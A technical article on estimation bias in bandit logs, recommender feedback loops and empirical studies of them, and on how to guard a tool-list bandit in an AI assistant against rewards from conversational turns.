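Γ · E[Z] → −σ for a worse arm, and
Γ · E[Z] → −(1 − 1/k) σ for one of k arms tied for best.

The bias therefore shrinks very slowly under UCB1, at the rate 1/√(ln T). The learner would need a trillion rounds to halve the bias it has after 1,000 rounds, because ln T has to become four times as large.

When there is a single best arm, k is 1 and the limit is zero. The learner pulls that arm in nearly every round, so luck hardly changes the number of pulls. Wang and colleagues show that the arm's average has so little bias that an operator can treat it as unbiased.

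Tied best arms are different because the learner keeps moving between them, and a little luck can shift a noticeable share of all pulls from one to another. Each gets a number of pulls proportional to T, so an analyst would expect its average to be very accurate. But the bias shrinks only slightly faster than the standard error and remains a noticeable part of the total error even after thousands of pulls. For a worse arm, the bias is proportional to 1/n, and Wang and colleagues argue that the main problem is the small number of pulls, so they conclude that the bias matters most for tied best arms.

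That ranking compares arms by their number of pulls. The formula gives a different order when the arms are compared at the same point in the same run. After 10,000 rounds of UCB1 with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected Z is about −0.06 for each of two tied lists that succeed half the time, and about −0.11 for a worse list that succeeds 40% of the time. Both values are small, but an analyst shouldn't assume that the averages of the worse arms are reliable.

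Exact ties are probably rare among real tool lists. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms behave as if tied when the gap between them is much smaller than f/√T. For UCB1 after 10,000 rounds, f/√T is about 0.04, so two lists with success rates of 0.600 and 0.605 might well behave as if tied. Their results don't cover Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, where the split of pulls between tied arms may never settle.

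### What happens to significance tests

An analyst might use the log to test whether an arm's true mean equals some benchmark. A test at the 5% level should reject a correct benchmark 5% of the time. For a tied best arm, the downward bias changes this rate, and how it changes depends on the question the analyst is testing.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied arms, normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.99, and 1,000 rounds of UCB1. A test of whether the arm is worse than the benchmark gives a false positive about 6.8% of the time. With ten times as many rounds, the rate is still about 6.6%. In stricter tests, the error rate exceeds the nominal level by a larger proportion, and a test at the 1% level has a true error rate of nearly 1.5%.

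If the analyst tests whether the arm is better than the benchmark, the false-positive rate is instead too low, about 3.2% by the same formula, so the test will miss some real improvements. In a two-sided test, which checks only whether the arm differs from the benchmark, the extra false positives on one side cancel the missing ones on the other, at least to leading order. The usual two-sided test and confidence interval are therefore close to correct.

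A simple correction is to add (σ/f)(1 − 1/k) to Z before a one-sided test. But this requires knowing σ and how many arms are tied for best, and the analyst presumably ran the bandit because they didn't know which arms were best.

### The price of a smaller bias

An operator could reduce the bias by exploring more, which means using a larger f. But Wang and colleagues show that regret grows in proportion to f² while the expected Z shrinks in proportion to 1/f. The product

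E[Z] · √(regret)

therefore approaches a constant that doesn't depend on f, for every arm except a single best one. Halving the bias costs four times the regret. If f grows almost as fast as √T, the bias nearly vanishes, but regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

This trade-off holds within the UCB family and for the plain average. It doesn't rule out better estimates from the same log. (Weighted estimators can restore valid confidence intervals when the policy chose at random with known propensities, which UCB1 doesn't do.)

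### When a biased average matters

A learner can choose well with biased averages, because its choices depend on how the arms compare and on how it handles uncertainty. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a worse arm's average is too low by about 2σ²/(f√n), while its UCB bonus is f/√n. For rewards of 0 or 1 and 10,000 rounds of UCB1, the bonus is at least 36 times the bias. When there is a single best arm, the bias helps slightly, because it lowers the worse arms' averages and leaves the best arm's almost unchanged.

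Selective sampling doesn't distort the posteriors that Thompson sampling uses. The probability of choosing an arm depends only on what the learner has already seen, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. Suppose someone collects coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the coins that land tails on the first toss, the average chance of heads is 1/3, the mean of Beta(1, 2), whether or not the person planned to stop after a tail. But this guarantee is about the average over all the coins, so it depends on a realistic prior. The estimate can still be biased for a particular coin with a fixed chance of heads.

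The problems start when someone uses the averages for a purpose other than running the bandit. If an operator reports the winning list's recorded success rate, later users will often see a lower one. If the operator reports the winner's lead over the other lists, that figure may be too high even when the winner's own average is accurate. Nie and colleagues give the example of a drug company that runs an adaptive trial to find the best treatment. The company may not care about the averages of the losing treatments, but other scientists may later use them to estimate how well those treatments work.

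Bias in old logs can also carry over to new systems. If a developer uses the recorded averages as the starting estimates for a new bandit, the estimates for arms that the old one rarely chose will tend to start too low. A cautious policy may then rarely choose those arms again, leaving low averages in the second log that seem to confirm the first.

Retiring arms is perhaps the riskiest use of recorded averages, because it's hard to reverse. An operator who deletes every tool list with a recorded success rate below 0.5 would delete all the dropped lists from the greedy example, although their true rate is 0.6. It is safer to give the arm a number of new trials fixed in advance and judge it on those results alone. Their average is unbiased because the number of trials doesn't depend on the results.

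Nie and colleagues test a continuous version of this idea, called data splitting. Each time the learner chooses an arm, it takes two samples, using one to guide later choices and saving the other for estimation. The averages of the saved samples are unbiased, but each uses only half the data. With two arms, 16 rounds and greedy choice, their mean squared error was 7% higher than that of the ordinary averages, so removing the bias made the estimates slightly less accurate.

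Their own method, the conditional maximum likelihood estimator, estimates the true means as the values that best explain the rewards, given the sequence of arms the learner chose. In the same test it removed about 92% of the bias and cut the mean squared error by more than half. It requires the exact rule behind the choices, and the learner must add random noise to them. Neither method can correct an ordinary log afterwards, so an operator has to plan for either one before collecting the data.

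## What happens when recommendations shape later clicks?

So far, each arm has had a fixed success rate, and the learner's choices have affected only how well it measured that rate. A recommender's choices can do more, because people click on what a site shows them and the site then learns from those clicks. Exposure may change the record of clicks while people's tastes stay the same, or it may change the tastes themselves. Better record-keeping can correct a distorted click record, but it can't undo a change in tastes.

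### Unequal records from equal items

Suppose a music site has two equally good songs, A and B, and each starts with one click. The site shows each visitor one song, chosen with probability equal to its share of all clicks so far, and the visitor clicks on it.

The first visitor is equally likely to get either song. If the first visitor gets A, A has two of the three clicks, and the second visitor gets A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both visitors' clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each.

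The same pattern holds for any number of visitors. The probability that A gets k of the first n clicks in one particular order is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!,

and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) possible orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. In the long run, A's share is therefore equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. It ends above 75% in a quarter of runs and below 25% in another quarter, so in half of all runs one song gets more than 75% of the exposure.

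Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who described it as drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. A's share settles down in each run, since the thousandth click can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Early clicks matter far more. If A gets the first three clicks, which happens in a quarter of runs, it has a 94% chance of ending up with more than half the exposure.

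An analyst who has only the clicks from one run can't detect the loop. In a process without the loop, A's true popularity could be a random number between 0 and 1, with each visitor independently choosing A with that probability. This process would produce every sequence of clicks exactly as often as the urn does. The sequence A, A, B, for example, has probability 1/12 under both. The analyst could tell them apart by starting again with the same audience. With fixed tastes, A's share of clicks would end up about the same as in the first run, whereas with the urn it would probably be different.

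A log of what the site showed also helps. If visitors click half the time, whichever song they're shown, the clicks still follow the urn, but dividing each song's clicks by its showings gives about 50% for both. The bandits in earlier sections keep averages of this kind, so they wouldn't rate A higher just because its total is larger, as a site that ranks songs by total clicks would.

Luck matters less when one song is better. If visitors click on A 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time, A's share of exposure eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a long time. Ignoring random variation, B's clicks grow as the 2/3 power of A's, so B has about 100 clicks when A has 1,000. If B's rate is 55% instead, B has about 560 clicks when A has 1,000.

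### When showing an item changes its appeal

Now suppose that a listener starts with a 30% chance of clicking on jazz and the same chance of clicking on folk. Each time the site shows one of these genres, the listener's chance of clicking on it next time moves 2% of the way from its present value towards 80%. After n showings it is

p(n) = 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ.

If the site shows jazz 100 times and folk 5 times, the expected click rates in the log are 58% for jazz and 32% for folk. These averages are correct, and the listener now prefers jazz, with a 73% chance of clicking on the next jazz track and a 35% chance for the next folk track. But if the counts had been reversed, the listener would prefer folk by the same margin.

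The log is therefore a poor guide to what the site should have played. A bandit's estimate for an arm assumes that the arm has a true mean reward μ(a) that doesn't depend on what the learner does. No such mean exists in this example, because the chance of a click depends on how often the site has already shown the genre. Weighting by propensity can correct for uneven exposure, but it can't recover the tastes the listener would have developed under another policy.

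The click rate for jazz rises with each showing, so the recommendations may be changing the listener's taste. But the rate could also rise if the listener's tastes were fixed and the site were learning on which evenings to play jazz. Separating the two explanations requires varying the exposure to jazz at random.

An assistant with several tool lists could also shape its users' later requests. A user who gets good results with the calendar may start asking for more calendar help, and the list that contains the calendar will then look better than it did at first.

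### Three models of the loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the case where tastes stay fixed. Each community had 100 users and ran for 1,000 time steps, with ten new items added at each step. Every user consumed one item per step and never the same item twice. Users knew most of an item's value to them in advance, but they also favoured items near the top of the list, multiplying the value of the item in place n by n^(−0.8). A user therefore chose the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than 6.3 times as valuable.

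They tested four kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, social networks or patterns in past behaviour. For comparison, they added one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users' behaviour was with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they tested whether each recommender produced more overlap than the ideal one.

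When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly too similar at first, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step on clicks they had helped produce, all four made users more similar than the ideal recommender did. The excess grew with each round, without a matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value also tended to be the ones whose behaviour had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

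*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender learns from ratings of its own past suggestions. It wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes, so it recommends the same films to both. A recommender that suggests films at random doesn't steer the two users toward the same films in this way.

Tastes themselves change in the model of Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. A single user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises the interest by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. The expected change per showing is

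δ (2φ(μ) − 1).

At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so with δ = 0.01 interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, while low interest tends to fall further by the same process. If the recommender keeps showing the item, interest goes to plus or minus infinity, which Jiang and colleagues call strong degeneracy. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest swings further and further from its starting point, even if it keeps coming back.

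A simulated recommender showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Under every rule except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. The user's interests changed fastest with a recommender that knew which items' appeal would grow most quickly, followed by one that knew the user's current interests, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Exploration lets a learner recover from early bad luck when success rates are fixed, but here it only slows the drift, because showing an item to explore also changes the user's interests. The best remedy was to keep adding new items, so that no item had to appear very often. UCB needed fewer new items than Thompson sampling because it tries every unseen item first.

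The rule Jiang and colleagues used in their simulation does not imply their claim that interest diverges for every item. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so it was negative for about half the items. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when a listener tires of a song, and the formula pulls interest back towards zero. Such an item still counts as weakly degenerate, but a move away from zero large enough to matter would take longer than any platform is likely to last.

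Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, ask how well a recommender can do when it must steer such a user. In each round it offers a menu K of k items out of n, and the user picks item i with probability

s_i(v) / Σ_{j in K} s_j(v),

where v records the share of past choices that went to each item. The scores s can depend on v in many ways, so choosing one item can make similar ones more attractive or less. The recommender gets only bandit feedback on these picks.

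The first result is that any algorithm can have regret proportional to the number of rounds T, compared with the best fixed probability distribution over menus, even if it is given the exact rule by which the user's preferences change. In some cases the large rewards come late and only to a recommender that committed early to one kind of content. By the time a learner has enough data to detect this, it can't undo the user's history.

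Better results are possible if the comparison includes only those mixes of items that the recommender could produce from any history. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm first steers the user towards a nearly even mix to learn how preferences respond, and then optimises. Its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). These mixes include, at least approximately, all sufficiently diverse ones, which Agarwal and Brown take as an argument for recommending varied content. But the result requires every item's score to stay at or above k²/n on a scale from 0 to 1. With menus of k = 5 items chosen from n = 100, the minimum is 0.25, which rules out users who strongly dislike some of the content.

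### Do the simulations only find what their authors put in?

A critic could object that these conclusions follow from the assumptions. Chaney and colleagues assumed that users strongly favour the top of the list, so recommendations were bound to change behaviour. Jiang and colleagues assumed that a click raises interest, which is most of what they then found. Running more trials averages out random noise but doesn't answer the objection, because the assumed behaviour stays the same. For example, *T-RECS* (2021) used a simulation tool to try to replicate the study by Chaney and colleagues, with 400 trials per recommender and training mode, but kept the same assumptions about users.

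Chaney and colleagues tested their random and ideal recommenders on the same simulated users as the others, so the excess similarity must come from how the other recommenders learn. This conclusion holds only in the simulation, and the effect could be much smaller among real people.

Some simulations use language models instead of formulas. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. They came to rate those genres higher, mainly after more than 20 pages, and generally rated very different genres lower. *SimUSER* presents this as evidence that the simulator can reproduce a known human tendency, but calls for further validation. The language model may have learned that tendency from its training text, so its behaviour is weak evidence about people.

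A feedback loop between recommendations and clicks may do little harm even when it exists. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) proves that when a recommender learns from popularity-biased feedback, its internal descriptions of different users become more alike until little more than noise separates them. At realistic settings, the descriptions did become more alike, but the measures of recommendation quality did not reflect this. An intervention meant to restore the differences reduced accuracy slightly.

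Experiments on real users answer the objection better. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, cite Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik and co-authors that comes close to rerunning the urn. Participants could download unfamiliar songs and see how often earlier participants in their group had downloaded each one. The groups started with the same songs, but different songs became popular in different groups. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

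Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10% of users and stopped for each user after one reminder appeared. In the sample, 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

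Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to the recommender's learning, not to a change in users' tastes. In their account, the recommender had shown some users so little celebrity content that it got few signals they would like it, a pattern the researchers call "self-censoring" feedback. The reminder supplied the missing signal, and the recommender changed its policy. This is close to a greedy learner that has dropped a good arm, except that here an outside intervention forced a new trial. The effect is surprisingly large, however. The averages include the four-fifths of treated users who never got a reminder, so the rise among those who did must be several times larger, after a single boosted clip of under thirty seconds. A new late-night habit could also explain part of the persistence.

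The strongest evidence here that recommendations change users themselves comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an index of attitudes on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

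Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so those accounts' posts still appear in the chronological feed. If so, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm had earlier. The researchers caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither switch changed party identification or hostility towards the other party. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is also far from the runaway interests in Jiang and colleagues' model.

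A large study of shorter exposure found even less. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that imitates YouTube and gave some people more partisan recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they detected no polarising effect on attitudes. Chaney and Stewart, who worked on the 2017 simulation, are among the co-authors. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough to test for quick persuasion but not for a feedback loop that develops slowly.

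Some older evidence points to users' own choices. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) quotes a co-author of an audit who says that randomly following YouTube's recommendations would probably lead to less radical content than people typically watch. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 Facebook study in which individual choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. But in the X experiment, the algorithm changed whom users chose to follow, which makes it harder to separate users' choices from the algorithm's influence.

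So real users do respond to exposure in ways that outlast it, which answers part of the objection. The long-run predictions are much harder to test. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) describes a trial on a platform for short-term jobs, where a new algorithm shifted recommendations towards active job templates within a month. The trial detected no increase in the share of active job offers that workers filled. In the paper's simulation, the benefits build up slowly and are still growing after 200 rounds. According to the paper, it is hard to say how much calendar time a round represents, so a month without a detectable effect can't confirm or refute the simulation.

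## Why should an agent's bandit ignore some conversational turns?

A bandit can also learn from rewards that its choice did not affect. When a user writes "thanks", the assistant sends a polite reply and does no work. The bandit then records a failure for the tool list it showed, although no other list would have done better.

A conversational turn is an exchange in which the bandit's choice can't affect the outcome that earns the reward. Greetings and small talk usually qualify. The same problem can arise when a bandit chooses something other than tool lists. For example, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, use a bandit to decide when an agent should retrieve stored memories and which ones, and the bandit learns from whether each task succeeds or fails. Other agents choose among skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. Benchmarks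 give these agents only tasks, but a deployed assistant also receives greetings, so its developer has to decide how the bandit should handle them.

### How empty turns dilute the record

Let m be a list's true success rate on tasks. Let c be the share of conversational turns among all the turns on which the bandit showed that list, and let d be the default reward that it records on those turns. In the long run, the list's recorded mean is

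(1 − c)m + cd.

If 60% of turns are conversation (c = 0.6) and each is recorded at a default of 0 (d = 0), a list that completes 70% of its tasks has a recorded success rate of 28%, and one that completes 50% has a recorded rate of 20%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. When both lists get the same share of conversation, the gap is multiplied by 1 − c, whatever the default is.

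A learner needs more data to detect a smaller gap, roughly in proportion to one over the gap squared. By that rule, a gap of 0.08 takes about six times as many results as a gap of 0.20, since (0.20/0.08)² = 6.25. For these two lists the figure is closer to five, because rewards in the mixture are mostly 0 and so vary less. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the learner needs about 46 results per list from tasks alone, or 226 from the mixture. If it ignores conversation, it still needs about 115 turns per list to collect 46 task results, but that is roughly half as many turns as it needs with the mixture.

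The harm is greater when the learner compares a diluted average with a clean one. The greedy learner that was given its old list's rate of 0.5 dropped a better list with a true rate of 0.6 two times out of three. If 60% of the new list's turns are conversation with a reward of 0, its recorded rate approaches 0.24, and the learner is certain to drop it.

### When the worse list comes out ahead

Dilution can also reverse the ranking of the lists if some get more conversation than others. With d = 0, a list with m = 0.7 and c = 0.5 has a recorded value of 0.35, while one with m = 0.5 and c = 0.1 has a recorded value of 0.45. The worse list looks better, and collecting more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

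A policy that draws a list at random for every message, without looking at the message, gives each list about the same share of conversation in any given period. The shares can differ if the developer adds one list just before a holiday, when people chat more, or if the policy uses the message to choose. (Weighting by propensity could even out the mix of messages behind each list, but it would leave the uninformative rewards in the record.)

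The shares can also differ because one list works better. Suppose the assistant keeps the same list for a whole conversation, and users write "thanks" after every success but not after a failure. A list with success rate m then gets an average of m thank-you messages per task, each counted as a failure, so its recorded rate is m/(1 + m). Lists with true rates of 0.7 and 0.5 have recorded rates of 0.41 and 0.33. They stay in the right order, but the better list gets more false failures because its users say thanks more often.

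Changing the default doesn't solve the problem. With d = 0.5, the two lists from the reversal example record 0.60 and 0.50, which is the right order. But a list with m = 0.9 and c = 0.6 then records 0.66 and ranks below one with m = 0.8 and c = 0.1, which records 0.77.

A default near 1 hides failures instead. *When Your Bandit Stops Exploring*, a blog post about an AI agent's own logs, describes a bandit that chose a category of work for each session. A session earned a reward of 1 if it produced any saved change to the code or other deliverable, and about 85% of sessions did, including inefficient ones. Five of the six categories had mean rewards between 0.89 and 0.97 and essentially no recorded failures, so the bandit had almost no basis for distinguishing them.

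### A neutral reward is still evidence

Recording a reward of 0.5 on a conversational turn favours neither success nor failure, but it still counts as evidence about the list. In the Beta update, it adds half a point to both α and β, so a hundred such turns move a new list from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(51, 51). The mean is still 0.5, but the distribution is now as narrow as if the learner had tested the list a hundred times and recorded fifty successes.

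If the list then succeeds on ten tasks in a row, its posterior becomes Beta(61, 51), with a mean of 0.545. Without the hundred neutral rewards, the posterior would have been Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 0.917.

The false certainty also affects whether those ten trials happen. Suppose the rival list has a known success rate of 0.6. Under Thompson sampling, a new list at Beta(1, 1) has a 40% chance of being chosen for the next message. At Beta(51, 51), its chance is about 2%, even though the learner still has no evidence about the list.

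A developer could instead record each list's current mean as its reward on conversational turns. This leaves the estimate unchanged but still increases its certainty, because α + β grows by one each time. To learn nothing from these turns, the bandit has to leave both parameters and the trial count unchanged.

Skipping a turn must also leave the bandit's existing evidence unchanged. Some bandits multiply old evidence by a number slightly below 1 at each update, so that they can adapt when an arm gets better or worse. *The bandit that forgot every reward* describes one in which every update to an arm also shrank the evidence for all the others by 1%. The bandit had selected one arm 261 times, but that arm's α was only 1.26 because updates to arms that were updated more often had erased its rewards. The fix was to shrink only the evidence for the arm being updated. If skipped turns still shrink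 the evidence by 1% each, a hundred thank-you messages will erase 63% of what the bandit has learned.

### The update guard

An update guard is a rule that decides whether a turn may change the bandit's estimates. For the assistant with tool lists, it could work like this:

```
for each user message x:
    is_task = classify(x, earlier messages)

    if not is_task:
        reply using the default tool list
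        log x as skipped
        continue              # no draw, no update, no forgetting

    a, p = draw a list and its propensity from the policy
    log x, a, p
    run the assistant with list a
    r = 1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0
    update list a with r      # even if the assistant used no tool
```

The guard classifies the message before the bandit draws a list, so its decision can't depend on how the drawn list performs. Any mistakes the classifier makes are the same for every list. The last line matters for the same reason. It counts a reply without tool use as a failure if the guard classified the message as a task and the task needed a tool.

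*Reward Model*, the documentation page for the bandit that treats each tool as an arm, describes a rule meant to prevent "bandit self-poisoning on conversational turns". Without it, a "hello" would count against every tool in the prompt. After each reply, the bandit skips the update if the agent used no real tool, and sending a text message doesn't count as using one. This is easy to build because it needs no classifier. However, a missing tool can also lead to a text-only reply, and the rule skips those turns too.

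Suppose the assistant gets 100 real tasks with a poor tool list. It completes 10, makes 5 attempts that visibly fail, and answers the other 85 in text because it has no suitable tool. A guard that judges afterwards mistakes these 85 replies for conversation and drops them:

| | Poor list | Better list |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | 45 |
| Visible failures | 5 | 55 |
| Text-only replies to real tasks | 85 | 0 |
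| True success rate | 10% | 45% |
| Recorded rate, judging before the choice | 10% | 45% |
| Recorded rate, judging afterwards | 67% | 45% |

The learner now prefers a list that completes 10 tasks in 100 to one that completes 45. Exploration can't correct this, because failures in new trials go unrecorded in the same way. If s is the share of tasks that succeed and f is the share that visibly fail, the recorded success rate is s/(s + f), so a list can score well when few of its failures are visible.

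The documented system makes quiet failures more likely by telling the model which tools the bandit has left out, so that the model can explain this to the user and suggest an alternative. That explanation uses no tool, so the guard skips the turn, and the record contains no sign of any harm from leaving the tool out. The system partly compensates with baseline runs, in which it ignores the bandit's choice and includes every tool that fits in the prompt. The recommended share of these runs is 20% for up to ten arms and 5% for more than fifty. They give new trials to tools the bandit has been leaving out, but the documentation includes no results from them.

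The same system also dilutes tools' records on turns that pass the guard, because it scores an unused tool 0 even if the task had nothing to do with it. A request for arithmetic provides no more evidence about the calendar tool than a "thanks" does. Suppose 5% of working turns need the calendar and the assistant always uses it correctly. Tools start at Beta(3, 1) in this system, so after 200 working turns the calendar is at Beta(13, 191), with a mean of 0.06. This mean measures how often people need the calendar, not how useful it is when they do.

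If the assistant keeps one list for a whole conversation, it can't judge later messages before drawing the list, and a poor list may make users give up and start chatting. It is safer to draw the list at the first message that asks for work and treat the rest of the conversation as one round with one reward.

### Which other turns to leave out

Greetings aren't the only turns on which a reward can mislead. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use a bandit to choose how an agent should draw on its past experience. It can read the old records directly, extract patterns from successes, derive a strategy from them, or derive warnings from failures. After each task, the agent logs the chosen mode and its reward, with three exceptions:

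- It doesn't log the first task, because the memory is still empty and all four modes amount to the same thing.
- It doesn't log a task if the software that measures similarity between tasks failed, because later lookups couldn't find the entry.
- It doesn't log a task that ended abnormally, for instance through an error in the environment, because the outcome can't be attributed to the mode.

The exception for the first task works like the update guard, since the agent knows before choosing that the choice can't matter. Leaving out abnormal endings is riskier because the agent learns of them only after choosing. If one mode produced longer instructions that caused more crashes, the log would omit those failures and the mode would look better than it is. According to the paper, the exceptions don't remove all selection effects from the remaining data.

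Some empty choices still get into the log. When the agent picks the warnings mode but has no past failures to analyse, it gets no guidance. The designers chose this over falling back to the strategy mode, so that the warnings mode wouldn't get credit for the strategy mode's work. But none of the exceptions covers such a task, so the warnings mode still gets the reward the agent earned unaided. For these tasks, d in the dilution formula is the agent's success rate without guidance.

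A system also needs a rule for what to record when a measurement is missing. *When Your Reinforcement Signal Lies* (Bob, 2026), a blog post published under the name of an autonomous coding agent, describes a system in which a language model normally graded each session. If that grade was missing, the system used a rougher one based on the agent's tool calls, with a minimum of 0.1. Both methods failed for two sessions in which the agent had submitted real code changes. The bandit recorded 0.1 for each, which counted against that whole category of work.

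Skipping the update would have avoided the false evidence, but it wouldn't have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the rougher grade never worked for this kind of session. If the missing grades come mostly from one arm, skipping those updates leaves the learner with little evidence about that arm. If grades go missing more often when the work goes badly, skipping also makes the arm look better than it is, just as dropping text-only replies does.

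### Short replies and classifier errors

A classifier that filters messages in advance will sometimes be wrong, but it can still remove most of the dilution. Suppose 600 of 1,000 turns are conversation and 400 are tasks, and the classifier catches 90% of the conversation but wrongly skips 5% of the tasks. The bandit then learns from 380 tasks and 60 conversational turns, so conversation makes up about 14% of its data instead of 60%. The gap of 0.20 between the two lists shrinks only to 0.17.

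Wrongly skipped tasks do more harm if they're unlike the rest. "Yes" looks like small talk, but after "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight?" it may be the most consequential message in the conversation. Suppose short confirmations make up 30% of tasks and the guard skips them all:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on long requests | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Success rate on confirmations | 0.3 | 0.8 |
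| True rate over all tasks | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Recorded rate with confirmations skipped | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The guard applied the same rule to both lists, and the recorded rates are accurate for the turns it let through. But the learner now prefers A based on data that omits almost a third of the work. If the assistant used A for the confirmations too, it would complete 30% of them instead of 80%.

The classifier should therefore read the assistant's previous message along with the user's reply, since a rule based on length alone will fail on these cases. When the classifier is unsure, it is usually better to count the turn, because a few extra greetings dilute the estimates only slightly, while skipping a group of tasks can reverse the order. An operator can also test the guard by letting the bandit choose as usual on about one in fifty of the turns the guard would skip, without updating the estimates.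 If the assistant often gets work done on those turns, the guard is skipping tasks.

### Rewards that arrive late

A conversational message such as "Thanks, that worked" or "no, I meant next Tuesday" may contain feedback on an earlier choice. The guard should stop a bare "thanks" from starting a new trial, but the system can still use it to grade the previous one. Each choice needs an identifier so that the reward goes to the list the bandit showed at the time, not the current one. The tool bandit in *Reward Model* has a command that lets a user submit a reward minutes or hours after the choice.

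A late correction should replace the earlier reward. Suppose a new list gets an automatic success, and the user later reports that the booking was wrong. Replacing the success with a failure gives the right posterior, Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33. If the system keeps both, it gets Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5.

The system should treat a choice as pending until its reward arrives, since recording 0 in the meantime would be another false failure. But it can't wait forever. If successful bookings produce a confirmation email and failed ones produce nothing, a learner that counts only completed records will calculate a 100% success rate for every list. The operator can avoid this by setting one deadline for all lists in advance and recording a failure if no reward has arrived by then. The deadline has to be long enough that real successes rarely miss it.

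### Letting the bandit see that a turn is conversation

A developer could label conversational turns for the bandit and let it learn from every turn, instead of skipping the conversational ones. If the bandit keeps separate estimates for conversation and tasks, greetings can't dilute the task estimates. All lists earn the same reward on a "thanks", so the bandit's choice on that turn doesn't matter.

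This works only if the model lets the gap between the lists differ between tasks and conversation. A common simple model gives each list its own effect and adds one shared effect for conversation, so it assumes the gap is the same on both kinds of turn. Suppose the two lists succeed on 70% and 50% of tasks, both earn 0 on conversation, and 60% of each list's turns are conversation. The shared effect captures the lower reward on conversational turns, but the model's best fit for the gap is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, the same diluted gap as before. If the lists get different shares of conversation, the shared effect does restore the correct ranking. Recovering the full gap of 0.20 requires a separate conversation term for each list.

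*More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a less rigid approach, in which the bandit estimates each mode's reward from the ten most similar past tasks and gives closer matches more weight. In an assistant that used this method, a "thanks" would mostly resemble other thank-you messages, so its reward would have little effect on the estimates for a travel booking. However, a short "yes" might also resemble those messages, which would create a similar confirmation problem.

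Another option is to add an arm that shows no tools. If the reward is only for work done, every arm gets 0 on a turn like "thanks", so the new arm needs some advantage there. A small penalty for taking up prompt space, such as 0.05 whenever a list of tools is shown, provides one. If the bandit's input identifies conversational turns, the bandit learns to show no tools on those turns and a list on the others.

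A bandit that can't tell conversational turns from tasks has to make the same choice for both. If c is the fraction of turns that are conversation, a list with a 50% success rate on tasks earns (1 − c) × 0.5 − 0.05 on average, while showing nothing earns 0 if every task needs a tool. The list is better when c is below 90%. Above 90%, the bandit learns to show nothing for every message, and the assistant fails at all its tasks.

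Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, builds a more elaborate version of this idea for a coding agent that stores past bug fixes. Two bugs can produce almost the same error message and need different repairs, so a stored fix that looks relevant may make things worse. The bandit, called RSCB-MC, has seven actions. Four of them put stored material in front of the agent in different forms, and the other three are to continue without memory, to abstain, and to ask for feedback. The reward is

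r = 2V + A + 0.5C − 4F − R − 0.001L − 0.01T.

V, A, C, F and R are each 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. V is a reuse that a check verified, A is a reuse that the user accepted, C is a correct abstention, F is a harmful use of memory, and R is a memory that the user rejected. L and T measure the time taken and the tokens used.

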